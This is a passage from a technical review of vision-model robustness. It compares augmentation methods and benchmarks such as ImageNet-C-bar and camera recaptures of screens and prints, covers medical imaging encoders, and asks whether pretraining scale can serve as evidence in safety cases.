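Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, more than most alterations did at full strength. Mirroring the picture left to right lowered the score by 6.9. Some of these losses are not really failures, because the alteration changed the correct answer but the answer key stayed the same. Mirroring swaps left and right, for example, and inverting the colours changes the colour of a car.

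## Whether augmented training protects against distortions it left out

Developers can distort training images themselves rather than rely on a larger dataset to contain enough distorted ones. This is called augmentation, and nearly all image models use at least random crops, mirroring or small colour changes. Training on blurred images makes a network better at handling blurred images, which is useful when developers know to expect blur. But nobody can list every distortion a camera will produce, so it matters more whether augmentation also helps with distortions that were not in the training data.

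### AugMix and its successors

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to get this wider benefit from simple operations, such as rotating a picture, shifting it, or reducing its number of colour levels. They left out noise, blur, brightness, contrast and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. For each training image $x$, AugMix works as follows:

1. It draws three chains of one to three random operations and applies each chain to $x$, giving $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$.
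2. It averages the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original picture, using a random $m$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

The blending keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations might not. AugMix does all this twice, so the network receives the original and two altered versions and outputs three lists of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $y$ is the correct class and $M$ the average of the three lists, the loss is

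$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_0(y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\sum_k p_i(k)\log\frac{p_i(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The left-hand term rewards the right label on the original image. The right-hand term is a Jensen-Shannon divergence multiplied by $\lambda$, and it is zero only if the network gives the same class probabilities for the original and both altered versions. Suppose a network with two classes gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on each altered version. It labels all three images "dog", but the divergence is 0.054, so training still pushes the probabilities together.

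On CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to small pictures in ten classes, a wide ResNet with ordinary training had an error rate of 26.9%. Using a single random chain per picture reduced this to 17.0%, mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss to the mixing reduced it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images.

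*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes a photograph through a network that outputs images, such as one built to sharpen them, while zeroing, negating or transposing some of the network's weights or activations. The resulting image usually still shows the same object, but with odd textures and colours. The model is then trained on these images alongside the originals.

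Other methods, such as Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning of CLIP on JPEG-compressed pictures, align embeddings instead of class probabilities. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) start with two copies of a self-supervised DINO encoder, a predecessor of DINOv2. One copy, the frozen teacher, receives the clean picture, and the other, the student, receives a badly distorted version. Training reduces the squared distance between their embeddings of the whole image and of each patch, and matches how strongly the class token attends to each patch. This stage needs no labels.

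### Mintun and colleagues' test

AugMix excludes blur from training, but averaging several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces something much like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that such resemblances explained much of the progress on ImageNet-C. In their first experiment, on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on images made by overlaying copies altered with one type of basic operation at a time. Geometric operations such as shifting helped with motion blur, but colour operations did not.

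To measure resemblance, they described each image change $t$ by its average effect on the features of an ordinary classifier. With $\hat f(x)$ the output of the classifier's last hidden layer for image $x$,

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of many augmentations sampled from the scheme:

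$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

Here $A$ is the set of sampled augmentations (100,000 in their experiments) and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. They call $d$ the minimal sample distance. They used the closest augmentation rather than the average one because of another experiment, in which they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had impulse noise. A few corrupted pictures can evidently be enough to keep error low, which gives some support to the view that web-trained models benefit from the occasional damaged picture. But a web-scale model sees each picture far less often than their models did, so it may learn less from rare examples.

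Mintun and colleagues then built 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine basic operations, and trained a network with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its network's error on it was above 0.6, so networks trained with closer schemes generally made fewer errors. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If augmented training helps because its distortions resemble those in ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, based on publicly available filters and noise generators, and kept the ten whose average effects differed most from those of ImageNet-C. Their test, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, plasma-like noise, sine waves and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50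 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed.

The table gives error rates in per cent and the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points. AutoAugment uses a learned selection of standard operations, Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of artworks, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and ANT trains the network on noise chosen to mislead it.

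| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
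| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain shrank. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. A developer choosing between them by their ImageNet-C scores would have had no warning of this. (The gains for ANT and DeepAugment are less exact, because those networks came ready-made with different training settings.)

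The average also depends heavily on which corruptions are in the test. Without the checkerboard corruption and one type of noise that resembles impulse noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Even DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which cut errors by 31 points on single-frequency noise, cut them by only about 2 points on dark sparkles.

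Mintun and colleagues tested one web-trained model, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, so its robustness differed little between the two sets, which is mildly encouraging for web-scale pretraining. The results for NoisyStudent training, which combines extra images with augmentation, were less encouraging. This training lowered the error of a small EfficientNet by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar.

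### Whether training on one distortion helps or harms others

A simpler experiment is to train on one distortion and test on another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took a vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and fine-tuned copies of it on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made little or no difference to accuracy on noisy or clean pictures, and training on noise did little for accuracy on blurred ones. The test set had only 1,000 images, so a change of a point or two could have been missed.

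Training on one distortion can also do harm. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% on a distortion that imitates the colour fringes of a poor lens. AdA, an adversarial method related to DeepAugment, searches for the distortions that mislead the classifier most. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports that when AdA generated these distortions with a single type of image network, a U-Net, errors fell by 3.6 points on weather effects and 6.2 on digital ones, but rose by 9.2 on noise and 6.7 on blur. Overall, the classifier did slightly worse on ImageNet-C than one without the extra training.

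The same problem can affect methods that don't alter the training images. When Yang and colleagues reset the early layers of a network trained with AugMix, its mean corruption error fell from 71.7 to 68.9 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.0 to 75.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. The network also lost clean accuracy, which may account for part of the rise.

Several experiments on large pretrained encoders can't settle the question because they test new pictures with the same distortions used in training. Alexis and colleagues trained a separate student for each distortion and tested it on that one. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning on LAION-C had the same limitation. Liu and colleagues trained their aligned version of CLIP on ImageNet pictures and found that it was also more stable on food photographs, but both sets of pictures were altered with JPEG compression.

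A held-out test can also be too easy. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, uses teachers trained on ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions and tests the students on the other four. Those four include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, but the main 15 already include three kinds of noise and four of blur. Mintun and colleagues had warned that the four were too similar to the main 15 to test unfamiliar corruptions.

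### The case for broad random augmentation

Mintun and colleagues' results also suggest training on a broad mixture of augmentations. A network needs only a few training images that resemble a corruption to handle it, and adding unrelated augmentations does little harm. A sufficiently broad mixture might therefore contain images similar to most distortions, including many that nobody has named.

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, took this approach. They draw image changes at random from three very general families. One applies a small random filter to the picture, another moves its pixels along a smooth random pattern of displacements, and the last changes its colours. For a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1, the colour change is

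$$v \mapsto v + \sum_{n} \beta_n \sin(\pi n v),$$

where the $\beta_n$ are random numbers. High values of $n$ make the change very jagged, so two nearly equal shades can end up far apart. PRIME then combines the changes in chains and blends the results with the original, much as AugMix does.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, PRIME's colour changes alone raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 27.3% to 67.4%, although PRIME never adds noise. This is probably because jagged colour changes make smooth areas with many nearly equal shades, such as a patch of sky, look grainy. Modas and colleagues also used distances between embeddings to measure how close the training pictures came to the test corruptions. PRIME's closest pictures were on average less than half as far away as AugMix's. PRIME's success on ImageNet-C is good evidence that breadth helps, but it fits equally well with Mintun and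 colleagues' explanation that resemblance to the test corruptions matters.

ImageNet-C-bar is the fairer test of PRIME, and Modas and colleagues ran it. These are their accuracies for ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | 48.3 |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 49.6 |

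PRIME was the most accurate method on both benchmarks. It gained 15.8 points on ImageNet-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so about three fifths of its gain carried over to the less familiar corruptions. The defenders are right that broad augmentation helps with distortions it doesn't deliberately imitate, but the network still mislabels about half of the ImageNet-C-bar pictures. Accuracy also didn't improve on every distortion. On the 100-class version, PRIME lowered accuracy on the checkerboard from 66.4% to 59.2%, a drop of 7.2 points, compared with 2.1 points on clean pictures.

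The benefit can extend beyond corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on ImageNet-R's renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. The methods did little to help a model trained on photographs of North American shopfronts classify French ones, perhaps because random textures and colours don't imitate a different style of building.

An augmentation's resemblance to the test distortions may not fully explain its benefit. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) considers whether a method produces some images very close to the originals. The methods that produced such images improved overall robustness, but StyleAug, which produced none, did not. AugMix and PRIME cover many kinds of change and also produce images close to the originals, because they blend each altered image with its original, so either explanation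 could account for their success.

### Why agreement between crops does not give exact stability

DINOv2 is trained to produce similar outputs for different crops of an image, much as a consistency loss would require, yet one-pixel shifts could still change its label on some photographs. AugMix includes shifts in its augmentations and adds an explicit consistency loss, but a ResNet-50 trained with it still changed its label between slightly shifted frames at 25% of AlexNet's rate, down from 43% without AugMix.

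Part of the reason lies in how these losses treat small differences. If two embeddings are an angle $\theta$ apart (in radians), a loss based on their cosine charges

$$1 - \cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2}.$$

An angle of 20 degrees gives a loss of 0.060, and an angle of 2 degrees gives only 0.0006, a hundred times less. Training therefore mostly reduces large disagreements and does little to remove small ones. Losses that compare probabilities behave the same way. In the earlier example with dogs, the divergence was 0.054 and no label changed. If the network instead gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 on the original and 0.49 on both altered versions, the divergence is about 300 times smaller, but the label flips.

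The loss also can't remove information that the two crops share. Both come from the same file, with the same camera and usually the same compression, so an encoder can keep traces of these and still give the crops matching representations. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that visual encoders retain these traces, even of processing too subtle for people to see, and that the traces can alter predictions when they happen to correlate with the classes. Randomly changing colour or blur during training would remove some of this information, but only the kinds that those changes affect.

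A network can also become more accurate without its internal features becoming much more stable. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of different layers of a ResNet-50 and found that AugMix narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in the deeper layers but barely changed it in the early ones. Gao and colleagues compared features near the end of their transformer for clean and blurred versions of the same pictures, and found them about as similar before fine-tuning on blur as after it. Both experiments used corruptions, but if augmentation with shifts works similarly, the later layers still receive a signal that changes with every pixel of movement and have to compensate for it.

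## Whether benchmark results carry over to real cameras and specialised images

A program adds ImageNet-C's noise and blur to finished photographs, whereas a real camera degrades a picture while taking it. Too little light leaves the picture dark, high sensitivity adds noise, a long exposure washes out bright areas, and the camera's software then smooths and compresses the result. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts, so a good ImageNet-C score may be a poor guide to how a model will perform with a particular camera.

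### Photographs of screens and prints

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs of 2,000 originals from 200 classes. For the 1,000 originals in the test half, they used 27 manual camera settings (combining three values each of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture) with the lamps on and off, for 54 conditions. They also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure under each lighting condition. They cropped every photograph to the original picture, so that photographs of the same picture differed only in lighting and camera settings.

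Unlike most objects, a screen gives off its own light, so Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed printed images under six lighting arrangements. Combining these with the same 27 camera settings gave 162 conditions. The dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs, including those taken with automatic exposure. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the "manual" columns are averages over all 27 settings.

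| Model | Originals | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP, 87 million parameters | 94.3 | 66.1 | 71.3 | 38.8 | 24.5 |
| OpenCLIP, 632 million | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
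| DINOv2, 90 million | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 44.5 | 28.3 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

The web-trained encoders did best in every column, but they lost a lot of accuracy. With automatic exposure, which most people would use, the larger DINOv2 lost 10 points on screens and 32 on prints, and the larger OpenCLIP lost 49 on prints. The averages for manual settings are harder to interpret because some combinations of settings destroy most of the visible detail, so no classifier could be expected to recognise the object.

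Photographing a screen did not in itself reduce accuracy much. At the best manual setting, Baek and colleagues measured 94.2% for the larger DINOv2 and 94.7% for the larger OpenCLIP, almost the same as on the original images. They chose that setting by its test results, so these figures are slightly optimistic, but exposure evidently caused most of the loss on screens.

Larger models did better, as with DINOv2 on ImageNet-C. On prints photographed with automatic exposure, the larger DINOv2 was 18 points more accurate than the smaller one. The smaller DINOv2 also beat the OpenCLIP model of similar size, which was trained on about fourteen times as many images.

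Choosing better camera settings can avoid much of the loss. Lens, a method by Baek and colleagues, photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture that gives the classifier's top class the highest probability. On prints, this raised the accuracy of the larger DINOv2 from 62.8% to 82.9% and of the larger OpenCLIP from 45.5% to 74.4%. The best possible choice for each scene would have given DINOv2 92.8%, so Lens sometimes kept a picture that DINOv2 mislabelled when another setting would have produced the right label. Taking all 27 pictures also requires 2.4 seconds, and a real scene may move in that time. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds but lowered a small EfficientNet's accuracy on prints from 39.6% to 31.4%, which was still above the 19.9% it reached with automatic exposure.

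In 2024, Baek and colleagues also used the recaptures to test augmentation, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the originals of their validation pictures. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to simpler colour changes raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Without any colour changes, replacing half the training pictures with real recaptures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. The fine-tuning used only about a thousand photographs, so it is a weak test of AugMix and DeepAugment, which were designed for full training runs. The ready-made ResNet-50 in the table, which was trained with both augmentations throughout, did much better on recaptures than the ordinary one. However, it is listed as pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, so the extra images may explain part of its lead.

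Both datasets leave out much of what happens in front of a camera. The pictures are flat and still, so the datasets don't include background blur from a wide aperture, blur from a moving subject at a slow shutter speed, or the way light and shadow fall on a solid object.

### Using synthetic tests to choose physical ones

A computer can corrupt a thousand images quickly, but photographing them under 162 conditions is slow. Wei and colleagues therefore asked whether tests on corrupted images can identify which images most need to be photographed. They ran 44 classifiers on the originals and on both sets of recaptures. The classifiers included 35 contrastive image-text models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 with linear classifiers, and supervised networks going back to AlexNet.

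For each classifier, they took the originals that it labelled correctly and applied nine corruptions, such as fog, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, at two severities each. If $y$ is the right class and $c(x)$ the image $x$ after corruption $c$, the image's score is the average probability of the right class:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18} p\big(y \mid c(x)\big)$$

The images with the lowest scores are the first to be photographed. A failure is a harmful flip between the original and the recapture.

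Wei and colleagues call a condition mild if the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy under it. Of the 54 screen conditions, 44 were mild, compared with only 51 of the 162 print conditions. For each ranking, the table gives the percentage of all failures under mild conditions that were among the 20% of images ranked riskiest.

| How the images were ranked | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 20 | 20 |
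| by confidence on the original | 58 | 36 |
| by response to small shifts, rotations and similar changes | 60 | 37 |
| by response to synthetic corruptions | 67 | 45 |
| perfectly | 88 | 64 |

If a developer photographs only the top-ranked 20% of images, even a perfect ranking would miss some failures, because under many conditions more than 20% of the images fail. On average, 17% of the correctly labelled images failed under a mild screen condition and 36% under a mild print condition. Ranking by synthetic corruptions found about three quarters of the failures that a perfect ranking would have found in its top 20%. But a third of all failures on screens and more than half on prints were among the other 80% of images. A developer can use the ranking to decide which images to photograph first, but not to conclude that the rest are safe.

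The ranking depends on the individual image, not just its class. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the probability that a failing image ranked as riskier than a surviving one fell from 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 on prints. Guessing would give 0.5. Using only six of the 18 corrupted versions, chosen at random, kept 81% of the method's advantage over clean confidence on screens and 92% on prints.

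Responses to small shifts and rotations were barely more useful than the classifiers' confidence on the original image, possibly because those changes were too gentle. They caused errors on only 2.0% of the images that the classifiers had labelled correctly, compared with 6.5% for the milder corruptions and 13.7% for the stronger ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its strength.

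The method has little value under difficult conditions. In 86 of the 162 print conditions, the classifiers averaged less than 20% accuracy and misclassified about 96% of the images they had previously labelled correctly. The ranking scored 0.51 in these conditions, which is close to guessing.

Synthetic tests can also help predict a model's overall accuracy. Wei and colleagues predicted a classifier's accuracy on mild recaptures from its accuracy on unaltered images alone, with an average error of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding its results on corrupted images reduced these errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points. They made each prediction for a model family they had left out of the fitting. This looks more favourable than Taori and colleagues' weak correlation, probably because bad exposure and sensor noise resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions fairly closely, whereas ImageNetV2 contains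 new but ordinary photographs.

A developer might instead have the system reject answers with low confidence. A threshold set to accept the classifiers' most confident 80% of answers on original images accepted 53% on screen recaptures and 19% on print recaptures, averaged over all conditions. Of the accepted answers, 10.5% were wrong on screen recaptures and 19.0% on print recaptures. The threshold removed many errors, but some wrong answers had high enough confidence to pass it.

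These results come from one pool of 1,000 pictures. Swapping the development and evaluation halves gave similar results, but did not test new pictures or a new camera. No one has yet checked by eye whether the object is still recognisable in each recapture, so some failures may be due to unrecognisable objects rather than the classifier.

### Small camera movements around an object

Moving a camera around a solid object reveals some surfaces and hides others, as well as changing the object's position in the frame. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested nine encoders on two collections. One has computer renderings of 8,200 household products, taken every 5 degrees around a full circle. The other has 1.5 million frames from real videos of about 19,000 everyday objects.

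Let $I_v$ be the picture from viewpoint $v$, $f$ the encoder and $N(v)$ the set of nearby viewpoints. The instability of the view is the average cosine distance between its embedding and those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{ins}_f(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)}\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(I_v),\, f(I_u)\big)\Big)$$

A view counted as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that encoder. About 3% of each encoder's views are therefore unstable by definition, so the study can show whether classifiers make more errors on those views, but not how common instability is or which encoder has the least of it.

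They clustered the unstable views into two groups. In accidental views, the camera's position hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. They call the rest out-of-distribution, but they inferred this from the pictures without checking the training data, so "unusual" is a safer name. Many of the unusual video frames are blurred or upside down. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent.

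| Encoder | Products: stable | Products: unusual | Products: accidental | Videos: stable | Videos: unusual | Videos: accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP | 96.0 | 81.8 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 81.2 |
| DINO | 92.4 | 78.4 | 69.4 | 96.7 | 83.4 | 70.2 |
| DINOv2 | 95.3 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 98.9 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

DINOv2 lost 15 points on unusual video frames, while SigLIP lost less than 1. On the rendered products, the losses were much closer, at 19 and 14 points, so the videos are weak evidence that captions help with unusual views. Each encoder also has its own set of unstable views. For any two encoders, the sets of unusual views overlapped by only 12% on average (shared views divided by all views in either set), compared with 52% for accidental views, so the encoders were tested on largely different pictures in the "unusual" columns.

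A moving robot will sometimes see objects from accidental views, which would trouble people too, since a painting seen edge-on is just a thin line. LLaVA-1.5, which is built on CLIP, described a dresser as a book from an accidental view and mistook a mattress for a computer from an unusual one. A system might be able to detect some of these cases. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise unstable views from the embedding alone, with 72% to 77% accuracy on the real videos.

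### Pathology slides and chest X-rays

Pathologists use slide scanners to photograph thin slices of stained tissue. *REET* (2022) describes a toolbox for testing how well models handle variation in these images. Laboratories use different dyes and prepare tissue differently, and scanners differ in resolution, brightness, contrast and compression. Images can also be noisy or out of focus. The toolbox simulates these changes and can search for the settings that reduce a model's performance the most.

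Most foundation models in this field learn from tissue images instead of web photographs. Researchers used the toolbox to test twelve of them under eleven simulated changes and found that the models were more robust than ResNets. Medium-sized models did as well as larger ones or better. Accuracy fell and varied more when the researchers made the test images less similar to the training images.

Encoders trained on tissue images can also pick up traces of the hospital that supplied the slide. The PathoROB benchmark measures how far an embedding reflects the tissue instead of the hospital, and the best possible score is 1. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports scores of 0.47 for Phikon-v2, 0.62 for Prov-GigaPath and 0.81 for H-Optimus-0, three large pathology encoders. Fine-tuning raised them to 0.81, 0.89 and 0.92. It improved the score of every model tested,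 as well as overall performance on three other sets of tasks. Large-scale pretraining had evidently left a weakness that a much smaller amount of targeted training could reduce.

On chest X-rays, a model can have the opposite problem of being too insensitive to small changes. Its embedding should stay stable when the change is a speck of dust, but not when it is an early tumour. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues tested the web-trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 and three medical encoders in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026). They added tiny circles, lines, squares or blurred patches to X-rays and trained linear probes to tell the altered images from the clean ones.

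A probe on the class token, which summarises the whole image, did no better than chance at detecting the smallest changes. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability of ranking a random altered image above a random clean one, was between 0.500 and 0.524. A probe on the patches containing the change scored almost 1.0. Both probes used the same run of the encoder, so the information was still in the patches after resizing and all the layers, but was missing from the class token. The medical encoders and a ResNet-50 had the same problem, so it is unlikely that web photographs or the transformer design caused it.

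Real lesions gave a similar result. Muthyala and colleagues used 1,462 calcifications, nodules and masses that radiologists had marked with boxes. The typical nodule covered only 0.19% of the image. When the probe used the class token, its AUC was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones of the same type. When it used the patches inside the box, its AUC was at least 0.899 for every encoder and lesion type. So the patches hold the information, but the probe used the radiologist's box to locate the lesion.

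An encoder that ignored such nodules would score very well on a stability test like those for one-pixel shifts. Testing it on diseases that affect a large part of the chest would not reveal the problem either. A developer who wants to use one of these encoders to find small lesions has to test it on that task.

### Pretraining on 2.1 million medical scans

The most encouraging result for large-scale pretraining in medicine comes from three-dimensional scans. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to reconstruct hidden parts of 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 datasets, without using labels. They then fine-tuned the networks for particular tasks, such as outlining an organ or tumour.

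To test them across hospitals and scanners, Harsy and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on another. They did this for seven pairs of datasets that differed in site, scanner, scanning protocol and patients. They measured the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the correct region $B$ by the Dice score, which is 100 for a perfect match:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

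| Model | Same dataset | New dataset | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, convolutional | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |

On new datasets, the pretrained network scored 4.5 points higher than the one trained from scratch. It was also about 4 points ahead on the familiar datasets, so most of the benefit came from better performance overall. The share of performance it kept when moving to new datasets was only 1.4 percentage points higher. Partner institutions also tested the models on their own data and generally found an improvement, especially when they had few labelled scans.

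Pretraining alone was not enough to produce this benefit. Merlin and CURIA are also pretrained radiology models, but on new datasets Merlin did no better than a model trained from scratch, and CURIA did much worse. Network design also mattered. On a set of pancreas scans, a network with a fixed structure scored 56.5 when trained from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining. A network whose structure was adapted to the scans' shape and resolution scored 63.7 from scratch and 67.0 with pretraining.

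This supports the view that varied training data brings robustness, but only for a specific kind of variety. The models were trained on scans from many hospitals and scanners, then tested on scans from others. All their layers were also fine-tuned on labelled scans for each task, whereas developers often use DINOv2 or CLIP frozen. The result is a good reason to collect varied medical scans, but it is little evidence that a model trained on web photographs would work equally well on scans from a new hospital's equipment.

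## Whether the scale of pretraining can count as evidence in a safety argument

Developers who want to put a pretrained encoder in a car or a medical device may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They may be tempted to cite the size of the training set as evidence, because the encoder's maker has usually published it, while tests with the system's own camera take time and money and may produce unfavorable results.

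*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, such as "this classifier keeps its label when the camera shakes". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the fact to the claim.

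A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, such as the objection that the camera-shake test used only daylight pictures. In Assurance 2.0, a recent method for writing safety cases, developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk, as Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

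A safety case also states the conditions under which its claims hold. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, a model that drives by camera and follows instructions in ordinary language. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated conditions are for a driving simulator, so the claim does not extend to real streets.

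### The argument from scale

Written out in full, the argument from scale looks like this:

1. The encoder learned from a very large number of web images.
2. Encoders that learned from that many web images are robust to small shifts and corruptions.
3. Therefore, this system will tolerate the shifts and corruptions that occur in its use.

The number of pretraining images is usually easy to establish, but it is much harder to show that the model is therefore robust. Whether the system is safe also depends on facts about its surroundings, which can't be inferred from the number of images.

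One defeater is that a huge training set may not cover the conditions of use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components in which developers check coverage condition by condition. A system that has to read 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction must handle 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A billion web images might include thousands of examples of some combinations and none of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. AMLAS allows for gaps, since most practical systems will have them, but developers have to find them and explain why they don't matter. A developer who downloads an encoder usually can't do that for the pretraining images, because few makers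 release them.

More images help with rare conditions, up to a point. If one web picture in 100 million shows a certain kind of lens damage, a random sample of 142 million pictures (the size of DINOv2's training set) would contain one or two examples, and a sample of 1.689 billion (the size of DINOv3's) about 17. But pictures from a factory's inspection camera may never reach the web, in which case no amount of web data will include them. In the experiments that removed drawings from LAION, adding more photographs didn't make up for the missing drawings.

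Test sets can also cover the possible inputs poorly, and Sahu and Carlan point out that if they do, the performance measured on them is weak evidence in a safety argument. They add that ISO 21448, a standard on hazards from car functions that work as designed but not well enough, requires datasets to approximate the real world closely but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

Another defeater is that a trend across many models doesn't limit how badly one of them can do. SigLIP 2 was trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs and still made more errors on ImageNet-C than DINOv2. Even predictors much better than training-set size leave a wide margin of error. When Wei and colleagues predicted a classifier's accuracy on photographs of screens and prints from its results on clean and corrupted images, they were off by about 3 percentage points on average. An error of 30 images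 in 1,000 is far too large if the system can tolerate only a few failures in 1,000.

Most of the evidence that scale helps is also about average accuracy, which can hide many changed answers, as it did for Qwen3-VL-2B under small shifts. Accuracy counts every error equally, although reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30.

### Fine-tuning, compression and updates

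Published results for an encoder may not apply to the model that a system runs, because developers often fine-tune the encoder for their task, compress it to fit the hardware, and replace it when a new version appears.

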